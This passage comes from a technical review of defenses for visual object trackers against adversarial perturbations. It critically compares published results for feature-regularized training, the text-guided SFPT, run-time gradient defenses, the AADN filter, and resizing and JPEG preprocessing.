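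Nobody appears to have published a test of these blocks as a defense for a single-object tracker. The closest match is *DensSiam* (2018), a Siamese tracker that uses a related self-attention module to improve ordinary tracking. The module is only in the template branch, so it would not filter an attacked search region. Modern transformer trackers use attention throughout, and the best version of Xie and colleagues' block also uses a form of attention. But attention without adversarial training is not much of a defense, since RTAA still lowered ToMP-50's precision by 28 points.

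Moving the blocks to a tracker would also create a new problem, because a square target fills only about a sixteenth of the search region under the usual cropping rule. An average over the whole region would therefore be mostly background unless the similarity weights favor the target, and an attacker can try to distort those weights.

### Training attacked features to match clean ones

Wu and colleagues took a different route in their 2026 paper on feature regularized adversarial training. They observed that attacked and clean features drift apart at several convolutional scales, that is, in feature maps of different resolutions. Their feature regularization loss pulls the two together during training. A typical loss of this kind, though not necessarily their exact formula, is

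L_feat = Σ_l ‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x)‖

where l runs over the chosen layers. A tracker needs one such sum for the search region and another for the template. Training then minimizes the tracking loss plus μ·L_feat, where μ sets how much the feature loss counts. The tracking loss is essential because a network that gave every image the same features would have a feature loss of zero but could not track anything.

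Aligning several layers particularly suits SiamRPN++, which matches template and search features at three depths of its network and combines the results. If training aligned only the deepest features, errors could still reach the output through the other two depths.

The loss also guides the search for adversarial examples, according to Wu and colleagues. Such a search looks for pixel changes that push attacked features away from clean ones, not just for changes that raise the tracking loss. A training step that relies on the feature loss alone for this search would run as follows:

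1. The training program runs the clean template and search region through the network and stores their features.
2. It adds small random noise to both images. Without the noise, the two sets of features would be identical and a squared feature distance would have a gradient of zero.
3. It changes the pixels, within the budget, in the direction that increases the feature distance.
4. It runs the changed pair through the network and updates the weights to lower both the tracking loss and the feature distance.

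The search in steps 2 and 3 needs no labels and does not depend on a particular output branch, which could help against attacks that use a different tracking loss. However, the perturbation that changes the features most may not be the one that moves the predicted box most.

Adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method for classifiers, gives reason for caution about such losses. It trained the network to give similar final scores to clean and attacked images, but Xie and colleagues note that its claimed robustness is disputed. Their own adversarial training, without pairing, reached 49.7% accuracy, compared with 27.9% reported for logit pairing under the same type of attack, though the two networks differed.

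Wu and colleagues say that their method transfers better across tracker designs than earlier defenses. For a retrained tracker, this presumably means that the same training recipe works on other designs. Their abstract gives no scores for this claim or for attacks designed without regard to the defense, so it doesn't show how much the feature loss adds to plain adversarial training. A fair comparison would use the same tracker, attacks and training budget with and without the feature loss.

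### Using a text description to repair features

Thermal video helps an RGB-T tracker at night or in fog but gives an attacker a second input to perturb. Wang and colleagues defend such a tracker with SFPT, a set of added modules that use a text description of the target. They reason that a phrase such as "An object of man" stays the same however the attacker changes the pixels. LRR also uses text, but to rebuild pixels.

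The base tracker is DropTrack, a transformer tracker with 12 layers. During training, a vision-language model called BLIP2 writes a description of the image, and a text network converts the description and a category label into features. SFPT then has three main parts:

- A **text prompt generator** combines text features with image features to produce a prompt, a short set of numbers that represents the description. A loss of 1 minus the cosine similarity keeps the prompt close to the original text features.
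- A **text-guided defense network** adjusts the image features using the prompt before they enter the transformer layers.
- A **fusion module**, inserted at layers 2, 6 and 12, estimates how badly an attack has damaged the features and decides how much to rely on the text.

The fusion module converts its damage estimate E into a weight, 1/(1 + e^(−(E − 0.5))), which is 0.5 at E = 0.5 and about 0.88 at E = 2.5. It uses such weights to mix features computed from the images alone with features that also draw on the prompt. Wang and colleagues intend strong damage to shift the mix toward the text. However, the training loss covers only the predicted box and the similarity between prompt and text, not the strength of the perturbation, so E may not measure damage reliably.

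Wang and colleagues' algorithm is a form of single-step adversarial training. It starts from random noise, takes one gradient step that raises the tracking loss, and trains on the result. Their stated objective, however, does not include this inner search for harmful inputs.

The table shows success scores on several RGB-T benchmarks for the base tracker and for SFPT at a perturbation strength of 4/255, with the recovered share in brackets. RGBT234 uses a close variant of the success score.

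| Attack | LasHeR | RGBT234 | GTOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, base tracker | 55.1 | 59.2 | 71.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.1 → 55.0 (99%) | 54.1 → 62.4 (163%) | 62.4 → 75.1 (134%) |
| FGSM | 52.1 → 54.9 (93%) | 59.3 → 64.0 (no damage to recover) | 60.6 → 65.8 (46%) |
| CSA | 54.0 → 55.7 (155%) | 56.5 → 63.0 (241%) | 61.7 → 73.1 (112%) |
| IoU Attack | 29.5 → 43.3 (54%) | 43.1 → 51.9 (55%) | 40.9 → 55.8 (48%) |
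| PGD | 21.3 → 30.2 (26%) | 35.0 → 43.6 (36%) | 32.1 → 40.0 (20%) |

SFPT did well against weak attacks. PGD, the strongest attack, lowered the base tracker's score on LasHeR by 33.8 points, and SFPT recovered 8.9 of those points. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they computed the PGD perturbations through the added modules.

The claim that SFPT performs about as well under attack as on clean inputs probably rests on tests with random noise. The main robustness results, at 4/255 with both template and search region perturbed, match the Gaussian noise scores exactly on all three benchmarks. Oddly, FGSM, which computes its perturbations to harm the tracker, lowered the LasHeR score by only 3 points, while Gaussian noise lowered it by 11. Either the FGSM attack was weak or the noise was larger than the stated strength suggests. CSA lowered the LasHeR score by only about one point, which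 is not surprising if its perturbations came from a generator trained against SiamRPN++.

The recovered share exceeds 100% when SFPT scores higher under attack than the base tracker does on clean video, as it often did on RGBT234 and GTOT. The modules may improve tracking even without an attack, for example because the text helps the tracker recognize the target. Wang and colleagues don't report SFPT's score on clean video, so their results can't show how much of the gain comes from defending against the attack.

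Their tests of individual parts, on LasHeR at a strength of 1/255, suggest that the text matters. The base tracker's success was 50.8 without a defense and 56.5 with SFPT. Replacing the text with learned numbers that carry no description reduced success to 53.5, so the text accounts for about half of the gain. Replacing the defense network with a U-Net, a common design for cleaning images, and removing the text gave 50.1, slightly worse than no defense. Randomly perturbing either the color or the thermal image during training, which Wang and colleagues call important, added only 0.3 points.

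### Retraining, extra data and attacks on features

Like other forms of adversarial training, feature regularization requires retraining each tracker, but it needs no data beyond the usual training videos. It adds no step at run time, unlike the separate filters for template and search region that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024. SFPT avoids a full retraining, but it needs paired color and thermal video, category labels, and a vision-language model to write the descriptions. Its added modules also have to run during tracking.

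An attacker can target features directly. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks for Visual Object Tracking* (Liang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) trains an attack network for Siamese trackers with one loss on the features and another that makes the predicted box drift. DFA also works in feature space.

Feature regularization should help most against this kind of attack, because it trains on perturbations that push features away from their clean values. But if the loss averages over the whole search region, an attacker could create a false target in a sixteenth of it and leave the rest unchanged. Even if the features there changed completely, the average change would be only about 6%, yet the tracker might jump to the false target. A loss that gives extra weight to the largest local changes would be harder to evade this way.

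SFPT's weak point is the prompt. BLIP2's description may be out of the attacker's reach, but Wang and colleagues use generated prompts to avoid running the text network continuously during tracking. The prompt generator has image features among its inputs, so an attacker who perturbs the images may be able to change the prompt. An attacker could also try to keep the damage estimate low, so that the fusion module relies on the corrupted image features. None of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tested was designed to do either.

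Their tests also leave out attacks that change the object's appearance in the scene. *Patch-based Adversarial Example Generation Method for Multi-spectral Object Tracking* describes a patch whose texture misleads the tracker in visible light and whose shape disrupts the thermal image's features. Such a patch can change a small area by far more than 4/255. It also affects both images, whereas SFPT's training perturbs only one image in each pair.

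## Removing perturbations with the help of the tracker's own loss

Another way to defend a tracker is to clean the pixels before it processes them. It is hard to decide what to change, since Liao and colleagues found in tests on classifiers that removing most of the visible noise may not help at all. Two defenses for trackers use the gradient of the tracker's own loss, which shows how each pixel affects the match between the tracker's output and a given box, to find changes that improve the match.

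Jia and colleagues published the first of these defenses in 2020. It computes the loss gradient for every frame while the tracker runs. The true box is unknown then, so the defense uses the last predicted box instead. Wu and colleagues' 2024 filter, AADN (auxiliary adversarial defense network), needs the loss only during training, on video with known boxes.

### Running an attack in reverse

The 2020 defense comes from the same paper as the RTAA attack and works in almost the same way. Like RTAA, it takes the last predicted box (in frame 2, the box the user drew) as the correct reference and labels candidate boxes as target or background by their overlap with it. RTAA's reversed classes and its randomly shifted and rescaled box serve as a second, false set, the pseudo labels. The loss compares how well the tracker's output fits the two sets:

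L_adv = Σₙ { [L_c(Iₙ, p_c) − L_c(Iₙ, p_c*)] + λ·[L_r(Iₙ, p_r) − L_r(Iₙ, p_r*)] }

Here Iₙ is the nth candidate, L_c and L_r are the classification and regression losses, p_c and p_r are the correct labels, p_c* and p_r* are the pseudo labels, and λ weights the regression part. L_adv is high when the output fits the pseudo labels better than the correct ones. Jia and colleagues describe their attack as minimizing this loss, but their update formula adds the gradient, which raises the loss and moves the output toward the pseudo labels.

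The defense lowers the same loss. In each frame it does the following:

1. From the third frame on, the program first subtracts a fraction γ of the correction it made to the previous frame: I₁ᵗ ← I₁ᵗ − γ·(I₁ᵗ⁻¹ − I_Mᵗ⁻¹), where t is the frame number and M the number of steps per frame.
2. It samples candidates, labels them using the last predicted box, and creates pseudo labels.
3. It runs the tracker and computes the gradient r = ∂L_adv/∂I, which shows how each pixel of the search region affects the loss.
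4. It subtracts a limited multiple of the gradient: I_{m+1} = I_m − Trunc(β·r), where β is a fixed weight and Trunc cuts off any value outside the range from −α̂ to α̂.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken M steps, and then passes the result to the tracker, whose weights never change.

The truncation in step 4 replaces the sign function that RTAA uses. Suppose β·r is 2.0, 0.3 and −0.01 for three pixels and α̂ is 0.5. The truncated rule subtracts 0.5, 0.3 and −0.01, so it barely changes the third pixel, which has little effect on the loss. The sign rule would change all three by 0.5. Jia and colleagues compared the two rules in their 2024 journal version and found that truncation improved the defense but made no obvious difference to the attack. The carry-over in step 1 helped the attack more than it helped the defense.

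Jia and colleagues describe the defense as estimating the unknown perturbation and removing it, but it can't recover the original frame. They limited its changes to 5 gray levels per pixel and allowed the attack 10. If the attack raised a pixel from 120 to 130, the defense's steps within one frame could bring it back only to 125. The defense also draws its own random pseudo box, which differs from the attacker's. In their 2024 paper, they acknowledge that the gradients of the defense and the attack do not agree, but say the defense still reduces the perturbation's effect. In practice, the defense modifies the frame as an attack would, but does so to make the tracker's output agree better with the last predicted box.

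The loss does not indicate when the defense should stop changing a frame. With a cross-entropy loss, the classification part for a candidate on the target simplifies to ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of "target". This is 0.41 at p = 0.4 and −0.85 at p = 0.7, and it keeps falling as p approaches 1. Ordinary cross-entropy flattens out once the tracker is confident, but this expression is linear in the gap between the two raw class scores, so its slope stays constant. The defense therefore keeps changing frames that the tracker would have handled correctly.

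### Results on the first two trackers

Jia and colleagues tested the defense on DaSiamRPN and RT-MDNet, both under RTAA. For DaSiamRPN, they perturbed and cleaned only the search region, not the template. RT-MDNet has no regression branch, so they dropped the regression part of the loss.

| Tracker | Benchmark and score | Clean | Attacked | Defended | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaSiamRPN | OTB100 success | 0.658 | 0.050 | 0.473 | 70% |
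| DaSiamRPN | UAV123 success | 0.592 | 0.026 | 0.465 | 78% |
| DaSiamRPN | VOT2018 EAO | 0.380 | 0.097 | 0.195 | 35% |
| RT-MDNet | OTB100 success | 0.643 | 0.131 | 0.420 | 56% |
| RT-MDNet | UAV123 success | 0.512 | 0.079 | 0.419 | 79% |
| RT-MDNet | VOT2018 EAO | 0.176 | 0.076 | 0.110 | 34% |

These scores come from the results table in Jia and colleagues' code repository. The 2020 paper's text gives defended success on OTB100 as 0.721 for DaSiamRPN and 0.653 for RT-MDNet, which would mean that both trackers did better under attack than on clean video. Those two numbers are almost certainly ratios of defended to clean scores, so reading them as success scores greatly overstates the defense. DaSiamRPN's defended precision divided by its clean precision is 0.639/0.886 = 0.721, and RT-MDNet's defended success divided by its clean success is 0.420/0.643 = 0.653. The paper also reports its VOT2016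 and UAV123 results as percentages of the clean score.

The recovered share is much lower on VOT2018, largely because EAO falls steeply when a tracker loses its target more often. The defense lowered DaSiamRPN's robustness score under attack from 1.447 to 0.674, which undoes 66% of the increase in restarts, but DaSiamRPN still lost its target more than twice as often as on clean video.

### Five trackers in the 2024 version

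In the journal version, Jia and colleagues extended the tests to five trackers and added the LaSOT and VOT2019 benchmarks. The trackers were RT-MDNet, SiamRPN++, SiamCAR (a Siamese tracker that predicts boxes without anchors), DiMP (which updates its model online) and TransT (a transformer tracker). The loss had to change with the tracker. SiamCAR, for example, needs an overlap-based regression loss, and DiMP needs the loss that trains its online classifier.

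The table shows the recovered share under RTAA. The scores are success on the first three benchmarks and EAO on VOT2019.

| Tracker | OTB100 | UAV123 | LaSOT | VOT2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 57% | 52% | 80% | 51% |
| SiamCAR | 40% | 44% | 34% | 24% |
| RT-MDNet | 56% | 79% | 31% | 39% |
| DiMP | 54% | 63% | 41% | 32% |
| TransT | 42% | 30% | 33% | 24% |

The defense helped in every case but rarely came close to restoring the clean score. It worked best on SiamRPN++ and least well on SiamCAR and TransT, which recovered less than half of their lost score on all four benchmarks. Four trackers recovered between 31% and 41% on LaSOT, where videos average more than 2,500 frames. Long videos give errors more time to build up, but length can't fully explain the low recovery, because SiamRPN++ had its best result on LaSOT.

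Jia and colleagues also compared the run-time defense with simpler ones on SiamRPN++. RTAA lowered the tracker's OTB100 precision from 90.5 to 3.3. Random changes to color and brightness raised it to 25.2, adversarial training to 31.8, Gaussian blur to 42.3 and the run-time defense to 53.5. Adversarial training recovered 33% of the lost precision, about the same as in Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning tests under RTAA. Blur recovered 45% and the run-time defense 58%, but blur needs neither a loss function nor a gradient and takes almost no compute. Jia and colleagues object that blur can degrade the image. They don't say how strongly they blurred the frames or how they did the adversarial training, so either method might do better with tuning.

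They also tested the defense against three other attacks on OTB100. Precision rose from 48.9 to 58.8 under CSA, from 57.5 to 75.2 under SPARK and from 64.4 to 72.4 under IoU Attack. They conclude that the defense protects well against gradient-based attacks, such as CSA and SPARK, but only to a limited extent against the query-based IoU Attack. The results don't support that grouping, because the defense recovered 54% of the precision lost to SPARK and 31% of that lost to IoU Attack, but only 24% of that lost to CSA.

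### A later test with the opposite result

Chen and colleagues ran the run-time defense as a baseline for LRR, using the official code on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. They tested it on three familiar benchmarks and on NFS30, which has 100 videos shot with a high-speed camera and played at 30 frames per second. Each cell shows the score without and with the defense.

| Attack | OTB100 precision (%) | UAV123 precision (%) | NFS30 precision (%) | VOT2019 EAO |
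|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTAA | 32.7 → 76.5 | 41.2 → 71.8 | 24.4 → 40.5 | 0.080 → 0.155 |
| IoU Attack | 75.9 → 56.1 | 70.5 → 57.0 | 42.0 → 27.0 | 0.153 → 0.136 |
| CSA | 47.2 → 31.6 | 46.5 → 41.4 | 19.6 → 13.1 | 0.089 → 0.079 |
| SPARK | 69.8 → 60.6 | 40.8 → 47.2 | 40.5 → 35.9 | 0.079 → 0.078 |

The defense worked on all four benchmarks against RTAA, the attack it was built to reverse, and recovered 75% of the lost precision on OTB100. Against the other three attacks, it made the tracker worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, though the difference for SPARK on VOT2019 was negligible. Under CSA on OTB100, the tracker's precision was 31.6 with the defense and 47.2 without it. Jia and colleagues had reported a gain of ten points for the same tracker, attack and benchmark.

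The two groups' RTAA results also differ. The attack reduced SiamRPN++'s precision on OTB100 to 3.3 in Jia and colleagues' tests, but only to 32.7 in Chen and colleagues' later tests, which used the attack code written for DaSiamRPN. Chen and colleagues' higher defended score is therefore partly due to a weaker attack.

### How a drifting tracker may misdirect its own defense

The harm most likely occurs because the defense takes its labels from the last predicted box. This is an inference from the algorithm, and neither group tested it.

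In the earlier example, an attack pushes the predicted box 40 pixels per frame away from a stationary target of 100 by 100 pixels. After frame 2, the predicted box overlaps the true one by 0.43. This predicted box is the reference in frame 3, so a candidate exactly on the target also overlaps the reference by 0.43 and gets no label under the usual thresholds of 0.6 for "target" and 0.3 for "background". After frame 3, the error is 80 pixels and the overlap is 0.11. In frame 4, the candidate on the real target therefore gets the label "background", and the defense changes the pixels to lower that candidate's score and raise the score of the patch 80 pixels to the right.

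The whole target is still inside the search region at that point, so an undefended tracker might find it again if the attack failed for a frame or two, but the defense works against that recovery. Its regression labels can go wrong in the same way. CSA tries to shrink the predicted box, and once it succeeds, the defense treats the shrunken box as correct in the next frame and pushes the tracker toward it.

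RTAA uses the same loss and reference box as the defense, so its perturbation in each frame is nearly the opposite of the defense's correction. In frame 2, both start from the box the user drew. If the defense cancels enough of the attack to keep the tracker on the target in that frame, the labels for frame 3 are also right, and so on through the video. CSA's perturbation comes from a generator trained on a different loss, so the defense may cancel less of it at the start. The generator also produces a new pattern for every crop, so the correction carried over from one frame may not fit the next.

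This account also fits Chen and colleagues' odd finding that, with the defense on, SiamRPN++ scored lower on clean OTB100 video (72.0) than under the RTAA attack (76.5). When there is no attack to cancel, the defense still pushes the tracker toward the target's previous position. This is harmless if the target moves slowly, but if a target 100 pixels wide moves more than 25 pixels sideways between frames, its overlap with the previous box falls below 0.6, and the candidate at its new position loses the label "target".

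Wrong labels don't explain why Jia and colleagues saw gains under the same attacks, but the settings might. They chose different step limits for different attacks, and they list having to set the weights by hand for each tracker as a limitation. Someone defending a real system doesn't know which attack to expect. Chen and colleagues don't report their settings. If they kept values chosen for DaSiamRPN, the steps may have been too large for SiamRPN++, and larger steps toward a wrong box do more harm. The labels and the settings could both contribute. Running the defense with the true box as the reference in every frame could separate the two causes. If the defense then stopped harming the tracker under CSA, the wrong labels would be the cause. Nobody appears to have published this test.

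The method is also slow because every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the tracker. Chen and colleagues measured 215 milliseconds per frame.

### Training a filter through a frozen tracker

AADN uses no labels at run time, so it avoids the problem of wrong labels. It filters images with U-Nets before they reach SiamRPN++. A U-Net compresses an image into a small grid of features and then expands it back to full size, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. AADN has two independently trained filters, a UNet-128 for the template and a larger UNet-256 for the search region. Users can switch on either or both.

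Wu and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, their work is the first research specifically on defending object trackers. They neither cite the 2020 defense, which came four years earlier, nor compare AADN with it.

The search-region filter turns a possibly attacked crop x_atk into x̂ = Def(x_atk, θ), where θ stands for the filter's weights. The tracker f then processes the template z and the filtered crop as usual and produces its two output maps. Training adjusts θ so that these maps match the true labels. The objective is the min-max problem of adversarial training, with the filter's weights in place of the tracker's:

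min over θ of max over δ of L_Dua(f(z, Def(x + δ, θ)), y), with ‖δ‖₂ < ε

L_Dua, which Wu and colleagues call Dua-Loss, is the usual joint loss of the tracker's two branches, with equal weights. It has two jobs here, since it both finds the perturbations and trains the filter to remove them. For each batch of clean search regions, templates and labels, the program runs the filter and tracker twice:

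1. It draws random noise δ_g between −ε and ε for every pixel value.
2. In the first forward pass, it filters the noisy search region x + δ_g, runs the tracker on the result together with the clean template, and computes the Dua-Loss.
3. It computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels and sets δ_adv = δ_g + ε·sign(∇ₓL_Dua).
4. In the second forward pass, it filters x + δ_adv, runs the tracker again and recomputes the loss.
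5. It updates the filter's weights to reduce the second loss and leaves the tracker unchanged.

The gradient in step 3 passes through both the tracker and the filter, so the training perturbations target the two combined. However, each perturbation is computed in a single step, which limits its strength. The filter is updated only on perturbed crops, which may be one reason it somewhat lowers accuracy on clean video. Training ran for 10 epochs with 16 pairs per batch.

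The written objective and the algorithm use different limits. The objective limits the l2 norm of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The algorithm takes a sign-gradient step, which changes every value by the same amount and suits a limit on each pixel. Wu and colleagues set the limit ε to 2.5/255. A search region has 195,075 values, so changing each by 2.5 gray levels gives an l2 norm about 442 times that limit. Equal changes that met the l2 limit could be only about 0.006 gray levels per value, too small to matter.

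The budget therefore only makes sense as a per-pixel limit. Even then, the untrimmed step described earlier can change a pixel value by up to 5 gray levels, while RTAA at its usual setting allows changes of up to 10. The filter thus trains on weaker perturbations than RTAA's, and how well it handles stronger ones is an open question.

### What the filter recovered

Wu and colleagues tested AADN against IoU Attack and against CSA and DFA, the two attacks that use trained generators. The attacks in the table are non-adaptive, meaning they targeted the tracker without its filter. Each cell shows the attacked score, defended score and recovered share. SiamRPN++ scores 0.695, 0.352 and 0.496 on clean video from the three benchmarks.

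| Attack | Input attacked and filtered | OTB100 success | VOT2018 EAO | LaSOT success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | Template | 0.527 → 0.665 (82%) | 0.123 → 0.279 (68%) | 0.393 → 0.489 (93%) |
| CSA | Search region | 0.349 → 0.561 (61%) | 0.069 → 0.154 (30%) | 0.180 → 0.359 (57%) |
| CSA | Both | 0.324 → 0.559 (63%) | 0.073 → 0.140 (24%) | 0.168 → 0.337 (52%) |
| DFA | Template | 0.467 → 0.612 (64%) | 0.139 → 0.288 (70%) | 0.369 → 0.477 (85%) |
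| DFA | Search region | 0.336 → 0.560 (62%) | 0.071 → 0.170 (35%) | 0.161 → 0.338 (53%) |
| DFA | Both | 0.355 → 0.555 (59%) | 0.070 → 0.131 (22%) | 0.170 → 0.357 (57%) |
| IoU Attack | Search region | 0.499 → 0.618 (61%) | 0.129 → 0.265 (61%) | 0.334 → 0.386 (32%) |

AADN helped in every test, and it helped most when the attack was on the template, probably because the template needs cleaning only once. For the two generator attacks on the search region, AADN undid more than half of the damage on OTB100 and LaSOT, but about a third or less on VOT2018. When DFA attacked both inputs, AADN lowered the VOT2018 robustness score (lower is better) from 1.892 to 0.985, compared with 0.29 for the undefended tracker on clean video.

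Wu and colleagues express the gains as percentages of the attacked score, which makes them look larger. For CSA on the template, they report an EAO gain of 127% because the score rises from 0.123 to 0.279, which is 68% of the EAO lost to the attack. When an attack drives the score close to zero, even a small recovery produces a very large percentage.

In their tests, Wu and colleagues also ran only the template filter when the attack perturbed only the template, and only the search-region filter when it perturbed only the search region. A real defender wouldn't know which input, if any, an attacker had changed. Running both filters all the time would avoid having to choose, but Wu and colleagues don't report how well that works when only one input is attacked. They suggest that filtered images no longer resemble natural ones, so filtering a single input leaves the template and search region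 slightly mismatched.

These tests also omit RTAA and SPARK. It would not be surprising if AADN did poorly against them, given the small training budget. Wu and colleagues did retrain the CSA and DFA generators against the filtered tracker, which considerably reduced the gains.

The results allow a rough comparison with the run-time defense. Both groups tested SiamRPN++ on OTB100 and measured the same clean precision of 90.5, and their attacks did nearly the same damage. CSA on the search region lowered precision to 48.9 in Jia and colleagues' tests and to 49.1 in Wu and colleagues'. IoU Attack lowered it to 64.4 in both. The run-time defense raised these scores to 58.8 and 72.4, and AADN raised them to 76.6 and 82.4. AADN's scores are clearly higher, even compared with the better of the two sets of results for the run-time defense. AADN also takes only about 5 milliseconds per frame.

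### Which part of the loss matters

The earlier comparison between the joint loss and each branch's loss alone covered attacks on both inputs. Wu and colleagues also ran it for attacks on the template and the search region separately. The table gives success on OTB100 under CSA.

| Input attacked and filtered | No filter | Both losses | Classification only | Regression only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
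| Template | 0.527 | 0.665 | 0.657 | 0.639 |
| Search region | 0.349 | 0.561 | 0.554 | 0.539 |
| Both | 0.324 | 0.559 | 0.550 | 0.545 |

The order is the same in all three rows. Classification alone comes within 0.01 of the full loss, and even the weakest version keeps at least four fifths of the gain. Wu and colleagues argue that perturbations from the combined loss are stronger because they attack both branches, and that this makes for better training. That may be right, but this experiment can't confirm it, because dropping one loss changes both the training perturbations and what the filter learns to restore. To separate these effects, they would have to generate the perturbations with one loss and train the filter with another.

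It's somewhat surprising that classification matters more here, because attacking regression did more harm to DaSiamRPN in Jia and colleagues' 2020 tests. CSA might explain part of the difference, since one of its two objectives is to lower the classification scores, which favors a filter that restores them. Testing against an attack on regression alone could give a different order.

### Moving the filter to other trackers

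Wu and colleagues present AADN as a module that works with other trackers without retraining. Under IoU Attack, they placed the search-region filter trained with SiamRPN++ in front of three other trackers: SiamRPN, the predecessor of SiamRPN++; SiamMask, a Siamese tracker that also outlines the target's shape; and OCEAN, which predicts boxes without anchors.

| Tracker | Success, attacked → defended | Precision (%), attacked → defended |
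|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN | 0.490 → 0.517 | 69.9 → 73.4 |
| SiamMask | 0.533 → 0.556 | 73.0 → 75.4 |
| OCEAN | 0.594 → 0.613 | 81.8 → 84.3 |

The filter raises success on the three other trackers by only 0.019 to 0.027, though Wu and colleagues call this excellent transferability. It raised success by 0.119 on SiamRPN++ under the same attack on OTB100, so the other trackers got less than a quarter of the benefit. Wu and colleagues don't give clean scores for the three trackers, so we can't calculate what share of the lost success the filter recovered. They also tested only IoU Attack, the mildest of the attacks in Chen and colleagues' comparison on SiamRPN++. These small gains are weak evidence of how the filter would do on these trackers under CSA or RTAA.

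The training method probably explains much of the drop. Every gradient used to train the filter passed through SiamRPN++, so the filter learned to produce images that suit that tracker's weights, whether or not they resemble the original frame. A tracker with different weights may respond to different details. Training a new filter for each tracker would address this, and it requires only that the tracker's loss be differentiable. But users could then no longer add the module to an existing tracker without further training, which is the main advantage Wu and colleagues claim for it.

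## Reconstructing each frame by resizing, compression or diffusion

AADN was trained with one tracker's loss and helped other trackers far less. A defense that only tries to make a frame look like an ordinary image could, in principle, work with any tracker. These defenses range from resizing the image, which needs no training, to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They clean one frame at a time and don't use the tracker's loss during tracking.

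### Shrinking and re-enlarging the frame

Shrinking an image averages neighboring pixels, which cancels out fine patterns. Suppose four pixels in a row have the value 120 and an attack changes them to 130, 110, 130 and 110. Shrinking the row by half averages each pair to 120, and enlarging it again gives four pixels of 120. The averaging also erases real detail of that size. An attack that raised all four pixels to 130 would survive.

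Chen and colleagues tested this on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, using the resize function of OpenCV, a standard image library. They shrank each image to between 0.9 and 0.1 of its width and height, then restored it to its original size. The table shows precision on OTB100 in percent, with the average over the four attacks in the last column.

| Scale | No attack | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK | Attack average |
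|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resizing | 91.4 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 | 56.4 |
| 0.9 | 86.5 | 49.3 | 80.3 | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.3 |
| 0.8 | 86.2 | 56.7 | 80.1 | 80.3 | 85.1 | 75.6 |
| 0.7 | 85.9 | 62.0 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 88.1 | 78.4 |
| 0.6 | 85.4 | 69.0 | 79.0 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 80.5 |
| 0.5 | 85.3 | 72.5 | 76.1 | 83.8 | 86.0 | 79.6 |
| 0.4 | 82.7 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 83.1 | 87.7 | 81.2 |
| 0.3 | 82.7 | 80.2 | 74.9 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 80.9 |
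| 0.2 | 80.8 | 80.3 | 72.0 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 79.2 |
| 0.1 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 63.3 | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.4 |

Shrinking each frame to a scale of 0.3 raised precision under RTAA from 32.7 to 80.2, recovering 81% of the loss. It also recovered 81% of the loss under CSA and 72% under SPARK. At a scale of 0.2, the tracker scored 80.3 under RTAA and 80.8 on clean video, so the attack had almost no effect. The remaining loss came from the detail that shrinking removed.

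Chen and colleagues say resizing has limited effect against RTAA, citing the rise from 32.7 to 49.3. That result is for 0.9, the mildest setting, and their table shows gains nearly three times as large at 0.3 and 0.2.

The exception is IoU Attack, where resizing recovered at most 28% of the lost precision and, at a scale of 0.3, lowered precision slightly further. The attack does little damage to begin with, and shrinking frames to 0.3 loses 8.7 points on clean video, so even removing the perturbation completely would gain little.

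Shrinking the image by a tenth averaged 71.3 over the same four attacks, while the best of the three fine-tuned ResNet-50 trackers averaged 68.9. Jia and colleagues' run-time defense averaged 56.2 in Chen and colleagues' tests, no better than no defense. Shrinking also kept more clean accuracy than any of them. Under CSA on the same tracker and benchmark, AADN raised the score from 49.1 to 76.6, whereas shrinking to 0.6 raised it from 47.2 to 86.0. AADN did much better against IoU Attack, where it recovered 69% of the lost precision. A learned defense that beats an undefended tracker may therefore have learned only to blur the image well, so the useful comparison is with resizing at a reasonable scale.

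That comparison also has limits. Chen and colleagues tested resizing on only one dataset, OTB100, and one tracker. Picking the best scale from the test results overstates the method's performance, but the average barely changes between scales of 0.6 and 0.3, so a defender who chose one in advance would lose little. The attacks appear not to have accounted for the resizing step, whereas attacks on the fine-tuned trackers were probably computed on their new weights.

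The benefit may also depend on the tracker. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) reports a similar test on multi-object trackers, which follow every person or car in a scene at once. On MOTR, color jitter, added Gaussian noise and smoothing recovered only 9 to 10% of the loss in HOTA, a score that combines finding objects with keeping their identities apart. On its successor, MOTRv2, they recovered 65 to 67% under the same attack.

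### JPEG compression

JPEG compression selectively removes fine patterns. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds the weight of each pattern to a multiple of some step, so any weight smaller than half a step becomes zero. The finest patterns get the largest steps. In the standard table for brightness, the step for the finest pattern is about 4 at quality 98, 20 at quality 90 and 99 at quality 50.

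A perturbation that randomly moves each pixel up or down by 10 typically changes each weight by about 10. At quality 98, rounding preserves nearly all of the perturbation. At quality 90, rounding removes many of its changes to the finest patterns but mostly preserves its changes to the coarser ones.

Chen and colleagues measured precision on OTB100 at five quality settings:

| JPEG quality | No attack | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK |
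|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 91.4 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 |
| 98 | 90.8 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 49.0 | 78.1 |
| 96 | 89.6 | 42.9 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 82.1 |
| 94 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 76.5 | 51.8 | 83.6 |
| 92 | 89.7 | 60.6 | 76.2 | 56.3 | 85.4 |
| 90 | 90.1 | 66.1 | 77.1 | 58.7 | 85.9 |

At quality 90, compression recovered 57% of the loss under RTAA and 75% under SPARK, but only 26% under CSA and 8% under IoU Attack. It lowered performance on clean video by just 1.3 points, far less than resizing did.

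Chen and colleagues tested compression only down to quality 90, which is not far enough to support their conclusion that its gains are limited. The score under every attack was highest at quality 90, and under RTAA it rose 16 points between quality 94 and 90. Everyday JPEG files often use a quality of 75 to 85, but nobody appears to have published tracker results at those settings, so the largest gain from compression is still unknown.

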